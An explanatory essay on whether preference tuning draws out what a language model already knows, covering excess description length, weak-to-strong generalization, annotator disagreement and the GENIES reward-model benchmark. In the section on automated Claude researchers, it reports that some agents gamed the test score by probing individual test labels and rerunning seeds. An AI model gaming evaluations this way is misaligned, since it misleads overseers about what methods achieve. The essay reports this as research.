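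Tuning only a few parameters can add only a little information to a model. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, too few to store the rules of arithmetic and several thousand English words. The model must therefore have already had most of what it needed to achieve half of what full tuning does.

This is good evidence for knowledge that takes many bits to write down, but preferences may take far fewer. Picking one of 1,000 concepts takes about 10 bits, so 1,600 bits could hold plenty of new information about what a group of people likes. In the invented example, tuning 100 parameters took the model halfway from 52% to 75%. Those parameters could have switched on an existing sense of helpfulness or recorded that these annotators want step-by-step answers. The 2025 paper presents its method only as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching.

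### Counting what the labels supplied

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count the information a model takes from its labels. They imagine Alice and Bob, who start with identical models. Both have the training pairs, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the labels one at a time, using a code based on the model's current prediction, and after each label they both train their models on it in the same way. Each label takes log₂(1/p) bits to send, where p is the probability the model gave it. A label the model confidently predicted therefore takes almost no bits, while a model at chance needs one bit per label.

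The total cost is the description length. Some of it is wasted on noise that no judge could predict, and the loss of the final model on new pairs estimates how much. Subtracting this leaves the *excess description length*, or EDL:

EDL = (total bits to send n labels while the model learns) − n × (final model's average loss on new pairs, in bits)

In the invented case, suppose the model stays at chance until it has trained on all 50 labels. Sending those labels takes 50 bits. A judge that is right 75% of the time, and assigns each choice a probability of 75%, has a loss of about 0.81 bits per pair. The EDL is then 50 − 50 × 0.81 = 9.5 bits. If a different model needed 5,000 labels to reach the same 75%, its EDL would be 5,000 − 5,000 × 0.81 = 950 bits. Both models reach the same accuracy, but the second had to take in a hundred times as much information from the labels.

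If the labels are random, the EDL is about zero no matter how long the model trains. The model may memorise the labels, but it gets no better at predicting new ones.

Donoway and colleagues look at both the size of the EDL and how it changes with the number of examples. When tuning elicits what a model already knows, the total is small and the EDL per example keeps falling, because most of the improvement comes from the early examples. The total is large in teaching, and the EDL per example may rise at first because the model must learn several things before any of them helps on new cases.

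The best evidence for this distinction comes from an intervention in which researchers taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured how much information a related task required. The prior teaching reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and turned the teaching pattern into the elicitation pattern. The researchers knew the knowledge was latent because they had put it there themselves. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports similar differences on reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, where a single example sometimes elicited a large part of a model's best performance.

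In the invented case, though, the two signs of elicitation can disagree. At 25 labels the model is still at chance, so its EDL is zero. At 50 labels the EDL is 9.5 bits, or 0.19 bits per example. The rise in EDL per example suggests teaching, but the tiny total suggests elicitation. If most of the improvement had come from the first two or three labels, both signs would have pointed to elicitation. Telling the two apart therefore requires knowing how the model improved over the 50 examples, as well as how well it judged at the end.

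A single example is also less likely to be enough when the label is a preference. In one of Donoway and colleagues' simplified models, one example singles out the right rule from many candidates. This works well when the label is a written answer, which can take many forms. A surprising preference label can also rule out many candidates, but preference labels supply at most one bit each on average.

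The framework covers supervised tuning, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to preference optimisation would require more work. A reward model may be an easier case, because its loss is already the code length of the label, apart from the unit. Anyone who trains one could compute its EDL from the loss on each pair before training on it and the final loss on held-out pairs. However, a newly added head starts with random weights, so some of the bits would go into setting it up. Donoway and colleagues describe a similar problem with output formats, which a model learns quickly and which can look like a gain in ability.

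EDL also depends on the training method. A badly chosen learning rate can make a model appear to need more information than it does. EDL measures improvement in prediction regardless of the cause, so a model gains bits of information by this measure whether it learns to pick the longer answer or to recognise good advice.

### What the output layer can capture

A language model computes an internal state h from the text so far, then multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) call knowledge superficial if changing W alone can capture it. They froze the rest of a base model, added a trainable correction to W, and trained the correction so that the model would imitate the next-token probabilities of the tuned chat version.

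On two tests for harmful and toxic output, the corrected base models matched the chat versions completely. On mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, they fell short:

| Model and test | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% |
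| Llama 2 13B, TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues found that the output layer captured 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. In a problem about the total cost of some pastries, the base model with the new layer copied the chat version's orderly steps and reached $204 + $160 + $330, but gave the sum as $894. The chat version correctly answered $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning changes mostly style but also something deeper, probably the ability to reason and to use context.

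However, "superficial" in this sense doesn't mean "known before tuning". The new layer learned to imitate the chat versions, which had been trained on human feedback, so it could pick up things that the feedback had taught them. The layer is also large enough to learn a lot. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 possible tokens and an internal state of 4,096 numbers, so W is a matrix of about 131 million parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo3-7B and found that it produced neither short programs nor high accuracy.

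They also object to the definition itself, because they see no reason why superficial knowledge must be linearly encoded. Suppose people prefer detailed answers to technical questions and brief answers to everything else. A model might represent whether a question is technical and whether an answer is detailed, but not the combination. No weighted sum of the two features gives the right choice in all four cases, so a linear probe or a reward model's linear head would fail. A one-sentence rule would still be enough to combine them. Whether the model already knew the preference therefore depends on the definition of knowledge, since the same model would fail a linear test and pass one that allows any short program.

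### A ceiling set by people

A tuned judge can also stop improving for a reason that has nothing to do with what it knows. If 75% of people prefer answer A and 25% prefer answer B, a judge that picks A will match a randomly chosen person 75% of the time. No judge can do better on that pair, however much it knows. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats pairs in this way, as having a probability that a person will prefer one response to the other. If p is that probability for a given pair, then

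highest possible accuracy = the average over all pairs of max(p, 1 − p)

To reach the highest possible accuracy, a judge has to pick the more popular answer every time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, prove the general result that when judges are scored by accuracy, the best one predicts the majority vote.

This limit is easy to confuse with an elicitation ceiling because both make accuracy level off. The invented model stopped at 75%, and 5,000 more labels did not help. If people split 75/25 on every pair, no further learning could have raised its accuracy. If they agreed on nearly every pair, much higher accuracy was possible, and something else was holding the model back. An elicitation ceiling should rise with a better base model, while the limit set by disagreement is the same for every judge on the same test.

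This limit can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. When opinion splits 75/25, two randomly chosen people agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a judge that always picks the more popular response agrees with them 75% of the time. A judge could therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still have room to improve. The limit also depends on how the test combines its labels. If each label is the majority vote of five people, the judge that scored 75% against individuals will score about 90%, even though it hasn't changed. Discarding pairs that people disagree about, as HelpSteer3 did with the widest splits, also raises the limit.

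Annotators disagree about many pairs in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the individual judgments behind two datasets of answers from chat assistants. They counted a pair as divided when annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreements they examined came from taste or unclear prompts rather than mistakes. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators were divided between a reply of 356 words and one of 53.

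A judge can also score far below this limit. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs rather than text. A single designer matched the panel 74.1% of the time. None of the nine existing models they tested got above 55%, while a small network trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. Disagreement among the designers can't explain the models' low scores. The 74.1% isn't a strict limit, though, because a judge that predicts majorities well can beat a typical panel member.

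Accuracy depends only on which answer a judge picks, so two judges with unequal knowledge can score the same. Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A, and one judge gives A a 75% chance of being preferred while another gives it 99%. Both pick A and score 75%, but only the first knows how divided people are. Its log loss averages 0.81 bits, compared with 1.67 bits for the second. If tuning moved the second judge's estimate from 99% to 75%, it would improve the model's knowledge of people, but a comparison of accuracy before and after tuning would show no change.

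Many reward models lack this kind of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested one from the Skywork series on MultiPref. On pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, it gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was still 76%. They also trained their own reward models, and using every individual label instead of the majority vote did not solve the problem. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judge models to predict the full spread of people's judgments. Zhang and colleagues had some success with a similar idea, a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores. On AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, it beat standard reward models by 0.16 at telling divided pairs from those on which people agreed.

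## Prompting and fine-tuning in the weak-to-strong experiments

If a strong model has already learned what people prefer, and needs labels only to identify which judgment to make, it should be able to learn from labels that are often wrong and still become more accurate than those labels. Burns and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in 2023 to find out how people might supervise AI systems that understand more than people do. No such systems existed, so they had small models supervise large ones.

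The researchers started from the premise that the supervisor only has to elicit what the student model already knows, so its labels need only indicate the task. They also saw that this could fail, because a student trained to match the supervisor's labels might learn to match its mistakes too.

### The experiment and its score

The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Each experiment has four steps:

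1. Tune a small base model on true labels for half of the data. This model is the *weak supervisor*.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half.
3. Tune a large base model on the supervisor's labels alone. This model is the *strong student*.
4. Tune the same large base model on true labels instead. This is the *ceiling model*.

For preference data, the true labels are the choices that people made. The researchers then test all three models on new examples and calculate the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

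PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling model's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of new pairs, the ceiling model on 75% and the student on 66%. The student has recovered 6 of the 15 points, so the PGR is 40%. A student no better than its supervisor would get 0%, and one as good as the ceiling model would get 100%.

PGR becomes erratic when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small. Le and colleagues report a PGR of 1,537.5% for one reward model. If the gap is only 0.1 points, for example, a student that gains 1.5 points over the supervisor scores 1,500%.

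A low PGR also has two possible explanations, which the formula can't distinguish. The supervisor's labels may have failed to bring out something the student knew, or the true labels may have taught the ceiling model something the student didn't know.

### Correcting the supervisor or copying it

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, including common sense, ethics and sentiment, Burns and colleagues found PGRs above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

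A student model can outperform its supervisor without having known the task beforehand. In a side experiment on science questions, the researchers randomly corrupted true labels until they were only as accurate as a weak model's. A simple classifier trained on these labels, using a pretrained model's activations, became substantially more accurate than the labels. Random mistakes follow no pattern, so they tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, and a learner can overcome them even if it starts with no idea of the right answers.

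A real supervisor's mistakes follow patterns, which the student can learn. Students often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have been copying some errors. This limits how much they can gain. A student that gives the same verdict as its supervisor on 95% of pairs can be at most five points more accurate. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more general version of this limit:

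student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C × √(disagreement between student and supervisor)

Here C is a constant, and error and disagreement are both measured on the models' predicted probabilities. Training on the supervisor's labels reduces the disagreement, so training for long enough removes the student's room to improve. In the paper's tests on preference pairs about harmlessness, with models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, more capable supervisors produced more accurate students, as the bound suggests.

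To counter the copying, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own verdicts. The student's target for each example becomes a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict (0 or 1)

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, while the student's prediction favours "correct", which counts as 1. The weight on the student's prediction is α. At 0.75, the highest value the researchers used, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This trains the student towards "correct", even though the supervisor's estimate favoured "incorrect". The weight rises from zero during the first fifth of training, so that the student learns something about the task before its own predictions count for much.

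With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is good evidence for elicitation, because the extra signal came from the student. The only outside fact the loss used was that half the answers in these datasets are correct, which the researchers used to set the cut-off above which the student's prediction counted as 1.

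In another experiment, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's opinion, so that the student could match the labels by repeating it. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain tuning, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. The students had the same pretrained knowledge as before, but tuning brought out less of it because the labels now fitted "repeat the opinion" better than "answer correctly". Human mistakes may be similarly easy to copy, since language models are pretrained on so much human writing.

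### Prompting compared with tuning

If tuning only brings out what a model knows, a prompt might do the same job. Burns and colleagues compared the two on seven of the language tasks: two on reading comprehension, one on science, one on social situations and three on moral judgment. Each example contained a proposed answer or judgment, and the model had to reply 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The researchers tested three methods:

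- a zero-shot prompt that described the task;
- a 5-shot prompt, which added five examples with true labels;
- tuning on true labels.

Both kinds of prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply as the models grew. Five-shot prompting became competitive with tuning only for the largest models, on many though not all of the tasks.

The researchers then replaced the true labels in the 5-shot prompt with the weak supervisor's labels, and accuracy fell. The models were evidently using the labels to work out which answers were right, because a few wrong labels should have done little harm if the examples had only shown what form an answer should take. For small students, prompting with weak labels did worse than plain tuning on them. For the largest students, it matched or beat plain tuning but generally did worse than tuning with the confidence loss.

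These results support the claim that a good prompt is enough, but only for very large models and for tasks with a correct answer. None of the seven tasks involved predicting which of two responses people prefer. The moral judgment tasks come closest, but judging whether an excuse is valid is different from predicting which of two long replies a group of annotators liked more. Burns and colleagues report no prompting result for their preference data, so their comparison doesn't show whether a prompted model would match a trained reward model.

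In the weak-to-strong chess experiments, tuning sometimes did worse than prompting alone. When prompted with only the moves leading up to a puzzle, some large models found the best next move more often before tuning than after tuning on a much weaker model's answers. The GPT-4 pretraining data included chess games, so these models already had chess knowledge that tuning could weaken.

Correct labels did not always help either. Models tuned only on correct answers to easy puzzles improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than untuned models, and sometimes slightly worse. This weakens the hope that people could label easy cases and leave the hard ones to the model, although large models trained on easy examples of the language tasks often did well.

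### The results on preferences

For the preference experiments, Burns and colleagues used the comparisons that OpenAI had used to train reward models for ChatGPT. They turned the base models into reward models and trained them on each pair once. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size. In the earlier example, where the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling model 75%, a student with a PGR of 10% would score only 61.5%.

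Going from the small model to the large one through models of intermediate size improved the chess results but not the preference results. Burns and colleagues wrote in their announcement that the confidence loss, which helped on other tasks, "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

Additional training without preference labels did help. Before training the student on the supervisor's labels, the researchers tuned it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and all the candidate responses, including those that people had ranked worst. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the peak added about 5 points. Together, the two methods brought PGR to 30–40%, close to the results on language and chess. But finding the peak required true labels,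 so Burns and colleagues call this cheating and include it only to illustrate what better stopping rules might achieve.

Burns and colleagues explain the gain from unlabelled responses by *salience*, meaning how readily a model uses a concept when several fit the task or the labels. After reading many assistant replies, a model might find "a good reply" a more natural way to make sense of the labels. This step did not use the preferences, so it could not directly reveal which reply people had chosen. However, people or stronger models had written some of the replies, and a student could learn from them what a good reply looks like. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this leak and suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, which they left for later work.

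The extra step also improved the models trained on true labels, so PGR had to be recalculated against a higher ceiling. This casts doubt on the idea that the ceiling model's accuracy reflects everything the strong model knows. Either the original ceiling model did not use all of its knowledge, or tuning on the unlabelled replies added new knowledge.

Burns and colleagues list the contrast between language tasks and preferences among their open questions. Part of the explanation must be that weak labels are bad at bringing out what the student could already do, since stopping training earlier improved the result without more data. But even the best combination left 60–70% of the gap open. Some of the remaining gap could be due to knowledge that only the true labels supplied, such as how much OpenAI's annotators cared about brevity or caution.

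### Probes before and after tuning

One further experiment looked at what tuning does inside the model. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the final activations of a strong model, the ones its output layer reads. They averaged the results over a subset of the language tasks, not preferences:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the untuned model, trained on true labels | 72% |
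| Tuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on true labels | 78% |
| Tuning on true labels | 82% |

If tuning only changed how much weight the model gives to concepts that its final layer already represents, the first probe should have come close to 82%, because a probe also works by weighting those concepts. It fell ten points short. After the model was tuned on a weaker model's flawed labels, a second probe closed 60% of that gap, so the tuning had made the right answers easier to read off. The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of models tuned on weak labels, which means their internal representations of the task were better than their answers showed.

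Tuning most likely reorganised knowledge the model already had. The model may have held the relevant facts in a form that no weighted sum could extract, for example spread across earlier layers or dependent on combinations of features, and tuning may then have brought them together in the final layer. But the weak labels were right more often than not, so they also carried information about the task, which could account for some of the six points. Tuning took the model beyond what it knew by the linear-probe rule, but perhaps not by a looser one.

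### What pretraining had already supplied

Burns and colleagues warn that many of the tasks may have appeared in their models' pretraining data, which they call *pretraining leakage*. For example, GPT-4's pretraining text very likely includes simple science questions much like those in one of their tests. This matters because a system that surpasses people could have abilities that nobody has demonstrated in writing, and those may be harder to bring out.

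*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of tuning, but does not test this. A prompt gives the model a text to continue, which should be easiest when the model has seen similar texts before. The strong 5-shot results of the largest models may therefore be partly due to familiarity with the questions.

An experiment with images did show that weak labels can work without such leakage. AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, labelled pictures for a stronger model called DINO, which had learned from images without category labels. A classifier trained on DINO's features and AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%. One trained on true labels reached 74.9%, so the PGR was about 41%.

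The best evidence on the role of pretraining in learning preferences comes from a much larger experiment. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 471 snapshots of two open models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, from different points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, using labels from a smaller model of the same family. Early snapshots were no more accurate than the smaller model. Later snapshots were more accurate than the smaller model, and then their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

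The training method, the supervisor and the preference pairs stayed the same within each series, so the improvement must have come from pretraining. This supports the weak claim that much of a tuned judge's knowledge was there before tuning. It is less informative about the limits of what tuning can teach, because the researchers froze each snapshot and trained only a linear head, which can't build new features.

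The use of frozen models also makes another finding less surprising. The accuracy of a linear probe on a snapshot predicted how well the weakly supervised student would do, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data (1 would be a perfect fit), and was a better predictor than the snapshot's pretraining loss. But the student was itself a linear classifier on the same activations, so we should expect its accuracy to rise and fall with the probe's, even though it learned from worse labels.

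### Theories of what weak labels bring out

Yao, Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical account, in which a task is a direction in a space with many dimensions and the student has to find it. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the target. They show that, for hard enough tasks and a limited number of examples, such a student makes no progress even with true labels. Pretraining helps by starting the student close to the target, where the supervisor's labels are accurate enough to pull it closer. Their simulations measure alignment with the target from 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction). Students that started at 0.1 never beat the supervisor. Those that started at 0.7 or above quickly beat it, then stopped improving, and with very long training their performance fell back towards the supervisor's.

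Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, apply a similar picture to reward models. They describe each prompt and response by a list of numbers x, and assume that the true reward is a sum of separate parts:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

Each θ is a direction that matters for one task. One might reward safe replies and another accurate ones. The crucial assumption is that, in pretraining, the student learned a *subspace* for each task, a small set of dimensions that contains the right direction, but did not learn the direction itself. A weak supervisor that specialises in one task labels examples that lie mostly within that task's subspace.

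Under these assumptions, Awano and Suzuki prove that a student with a simple two-layer network finds the direction. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the number of dimensions in the subspace, and doesn't depend on the size of the whole space. They also prove that the student retains its prior knowledge of other tasks if those tasks occupy enough of its network. The theory could also explain the gain from unlabelled ChatGPT replies. Tuning on relevant text may concentrate the student on the right subspace before it is trained on labels.

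Awano and Suzuki call this process elicitation, but the student learns much of what it needs from the labels. In their simulation, the subspace has 128 dimensions out of 1,024, and a random direction within it typically has an alignment of about 0.09 (1/√128) with the target. Training on the supervisor's labels raised the alignment to about 0.95 in the parts of the network that started out well placed. Such a student starts with a set of features that could matter and learns from the labels which combination of them does. If the target is what a group of people likes, the student has learned something new about those people from the labels.

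The theory also does not explain the most striking result of 2023. Awano and Suzuki assume that the supervisor already has almost exactly the right direction, and the supervisor's errors limit the accuracy they can guarantee for the student. Their student surpasses its supervisor only because it can still do other tasks, which the supervisor never learned. They used synthetic data in their experiments and did not analyse the training of the network's second layer, which turns the features into a reward.

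### Claude agents that search for better methods

Until 2026, a lack of good methods could explain low PGRs on preference data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ones. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion. Their training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test used new pairs from the same two datasets, along with RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which the models had not trained on.

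Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23, or 23%. They also tried a zero-shot prompt that Anthropic had carefully optimised for its own base models. Across chat, mathematics and coding, most of these baselines reached only about 0.2. In five days, and at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97. Some of their methods draw on what the student already knows, while others only make better use of the supervisor's labels:

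| Method | What it adds to plain tuning on weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | A direction found in the student's activations without labels, then rewards for giving the same verdict in both answer orders | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | The base model's own zero-shot judgments, combined with the supervisor's | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | A filter that keeps the half of the labels that best fit how the student represents the pairs | 0.75 |
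| Confidence curriculum | Training first on the labels of which the supervisor was surest | 0.68 |

Taken at face value, a PGR of 0.97 means that this student would have learned almost nothing more from true labels than it could from a much weaker judge and its own pretraining. That would be the best evidence so far that tuning mostly brings out preferences the model already knows. It also suggests that the 10% recovered in 2023 was due more to poor methods than to missing knowledge, although the models and data were different.

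However, the score is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set, used to choose between methods. Some agents retrained with many random seeds and kept the highest-scoring run. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup, but choosing the best of many honest attempts also inflates a score. In addition, RewardBench 2, which is part of the test, mostly doesn't measure preferences.

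The methods only partly carried over to other tasks. With some settings adjusted but the method unchanged, the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the code results worse. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot judgments, which were much weaker for code.

The most informative test for preferences was a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's production data. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method used as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the posterior-label method, which had scored 0.78.

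This method uses Bayes' rule to decide when to overrule the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor prefers response B, and is right on about 70% of pairs like this one. If the base model's own judgment gives A an 80% chance of being better, the combined chance for A is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so the new label favours A. If the base model gives A only 55%, the same calculation gives about 34%, and the supervisor's choice stands. The method can therefore correct labels only where the base model has a firm opinion of its own.

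On the production data, the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels when it was asked to choose between A and B with a single token. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they neither let it reason before choosing nor compared the likelihoods it assigned to the responses themselves. If they are right, a better prompt could make the method work on a large model. Alternatively, the base model may not have known what these particular annotators wanted, in which case no prompt would help unless it included that information.

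## Trained reward models against zero-shot judgment on unfamiliar tasks

A reward model that has learned what people prefer should still pick the better response on tasks unlike its training data, but one that has learned only patterns specific to that data may do no better than the same model did before tuning. Comparing trained reward models with zero-shot judgment on such tasks is therefore a fairly direct test of the elicitation ceiling, provided the untuned model is tested in a way that lets it use what it already knows.

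In 2023, Clymer and colleagues compared trained reward models with zero-shot judgment using GENIES, a testbed for how reward models handle distribution shifts. On its hardest shifts, the trained models barely beat zero-shot judgment, and on a few they did worse. These results may be evidence of a limit on what tuning can teach, depending on what "zero-shot" meant in the experiment and how well the same model did after training on the new task itself.

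### The GENIES testbed

In each of the 69 shifts, the reward model trains on a source dataset and the researchers test it on a target dataset. The shifts fall into eight categories. Six change the material drastically, for example from Python programming to US history, from easy puzzles to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. The other two test for particular mistakes. In one shift, the better response is always the shorter one during training and always the longer one in the test. Another tests whether a model favours disobedient responses when the prompt mentions a reward for disobeying, such as $100 for answering in capitals after an instruction not to.

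The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 varied shifts between training and test data, selected from a larger collection because ordinary tuning did badly on them. Its results therefore understate how well tuning usually carries over. On one of the shifts left out, a model tuned on Python problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

Most of the labels record which response follows an instruction, not which one people liked. ChatGPT wrote many of the bad responses and was told to make their failures hard to spot. Some labels do reflect what people liked, such as those recording which of two comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView got more upvotes. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94% of the labels on average, but with only 14 of 23 on ChangeMyView.

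The main experiments used LLaMA-30B, a base model from Meta that is now several generations old, and compared seven methods of adapting it:

- *Few-shot prompting* puts five examples from the source dataset in the prompt.
- *LoRA* trains small added matrices along with a new reward head.
- *Prompt-tuning* trains a short string of vectors that stands in front of the text, and leaves the model's weights alone.
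- *Mass mean shift* averages the model's activations on good responses, subtracts the average on bad ones, and uses the resulting direction to judge new pairs.
- *Linear artificial tomography* works similarly but reads other activations and can use a different prompt.
- *Contrast-consistent search* uses no labels. It adds "Yes" or "No" after a question about whether the response follows the instruction, and looks for a direction that treats the two as opposites.
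- *Contrastive representation arithmetic* combines these "Yes" and "No" versions with labelled averages.

Mass mean shift is the most successful of them and one of the simplest. It picks response A if the difference between the activations for A and B points in the same general direction as the average difference between good and bad responses in the source data. It uses only the 48 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose activations best predict the source labels.

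### Measuring what a method draws out

A raw accuracy figure can't distinguish a method that fails to draw out a model's knowledge from a model that has none. Clymer and colleagues therefore compare three accuracies on the target task:

- S is the accuracy after adapting the model with source data.
- Z is the accuracy of zero-shot judgment.
- T is the *target-tuned capability*, the accuracy after adapting the model with data from the target task itself, using whichever method works best.

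They then define two scores:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Suppose zero-shot judgment is right on 45% of new pairs, a model tuned on another task is right on 60%, and one tuned on the target task is right on 95%. Elicitation is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63. Differential elicitation is (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.95, or about 0.16. If tuning on the other task worked as well as tuning on the target task, differential elicitation would reach its maximum of (0.95 − 0.45) / 0.95, or about 0.53.

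The researchers used at most 650 target examples to estimate T. LoRA gave the best result on 81% of the target datasets. Some datasets contained giveaways that would have inflated T, so the researchers tuned and tested on cleaned versions of them.

### The results on the 15 hardest shifts

The benchmark results for Clymer and colleagues' methods, averaged over the 15 shifts, were:

| Method | Differential elicitation (maximum about 48%) | Accuracy when trained on the target tasks |
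|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 12% | 86% |
| Linear artificial tomography (better prompt) | 9% | 84% |
| Contrastive representation arithmetic | 9% | 85% |
| LoRA | 4% | 94% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 4% | 53% |
| Few-shot prompting | 1% | 61% |
| Zero-shot judgment | 0% | 55% |
| Prompt-tuning | −1% | 84% |
| Guessing | −1% | 50% |

The best method achieved a quarter of the possible gain but scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. LoRA was the most accurate method when trained on the target tasks but lost most of that advantage when trained on other data. Methods that only read a direction from the model's activations generalized better, perhaps because they had less freedom to fit the source data.

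Zero-shot judgment did about as well as guessing on average, but it was good on some tasks and terrible on others. The breakdown by shift implies that it beat guessing on seven shifts, did worse on seven and tied on one.

A method can therefore beat zero-shot judgment on some shifts without judging well. When the better response was always the longer one, zero-shot judgment was almost always wrong, so guessing would have scored a differential elicitation of 52%. Mass mean shift scored 63% there, by far its largest gain, but most of that came from avoiding zero-shot judgment's consistent errors.

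On two shifts, none of the trained methods in the breakdown beat zero-shot judgment. One was from easy programming problems to hard ones, and the other was from general instructions and exam questions to Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles.

| Method | Easy to hard programming | General instructions to Raven's matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive representation arithmetic | 0% | −7% |
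| LoRA | −6% | −17% |
| Mass mean shift | −9% | −8% |
| Contrast-consistent search | −23% | −27% |
| Linear artificial tomography | −24% | −10% |
| Guessing | −28% | −28% |

Zero-shot judgment was unusually good on both. If T was between 90% and 100%, the scores for guessing imply that it picked the right response about 75% to 78% of the time. The breakdown omits few-shot prompting and prompt-tuning, so one of them may have done better. Its averages are also higher than the headline results (8% for LoRA instead of 4%), which is a reason to give little weight to differences of a few points.

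### Why losing to zero-shot judgment doesn't prove a ceiling

An elicitation ceiling at the level of zero-shot judgment would mean that no tuning could get past it. LoRA got far past it, with 94% against 55%, when it trained on the target tasks. Clymer and colleagues also tested combinations outside the benchmark, and some of these separate the two kinds of failure very clearly:

| Training data | Test | Zero-shot (Z) | Tuned on other data (S) | Tuned on the target task (T) |
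|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Questions about personality | 87% | 65% | 100% |
| Raven's matrices | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 37% | 13% | 100% |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 14% | 12% | 100% |
| Raven's matrices | Going along with a user's mistake | 52% | 94% | 97% |

In the first three rows, the model did worse after tuning on other data than with no tuning, although it could reach 100%. The source labels had brought out the wrong way of judging. This was the usual reason tuned models failed to beat zero-shot judgment, since T was close to 1 on most of the 69 shifts.

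The tuned models' wrong way of judging may have come from pretraining. A LoRA-tuned LLaMA-30B was right on 66% of target pairs on average, but it agreed with the untuned model's zero-shot choice on 70%. The reward head started with random weights, so its design did not favour text to which the base model gave a high probability. Clymer and colleagues suspect that tuning picks up features common in pretraining text, such as the manner of a helpful and agreeable person, though they consider their evidence for this weak. If they are right, tuning drew on pretrained concepts, as premise 2 of the ceiling argument says, but on the wrong ones.

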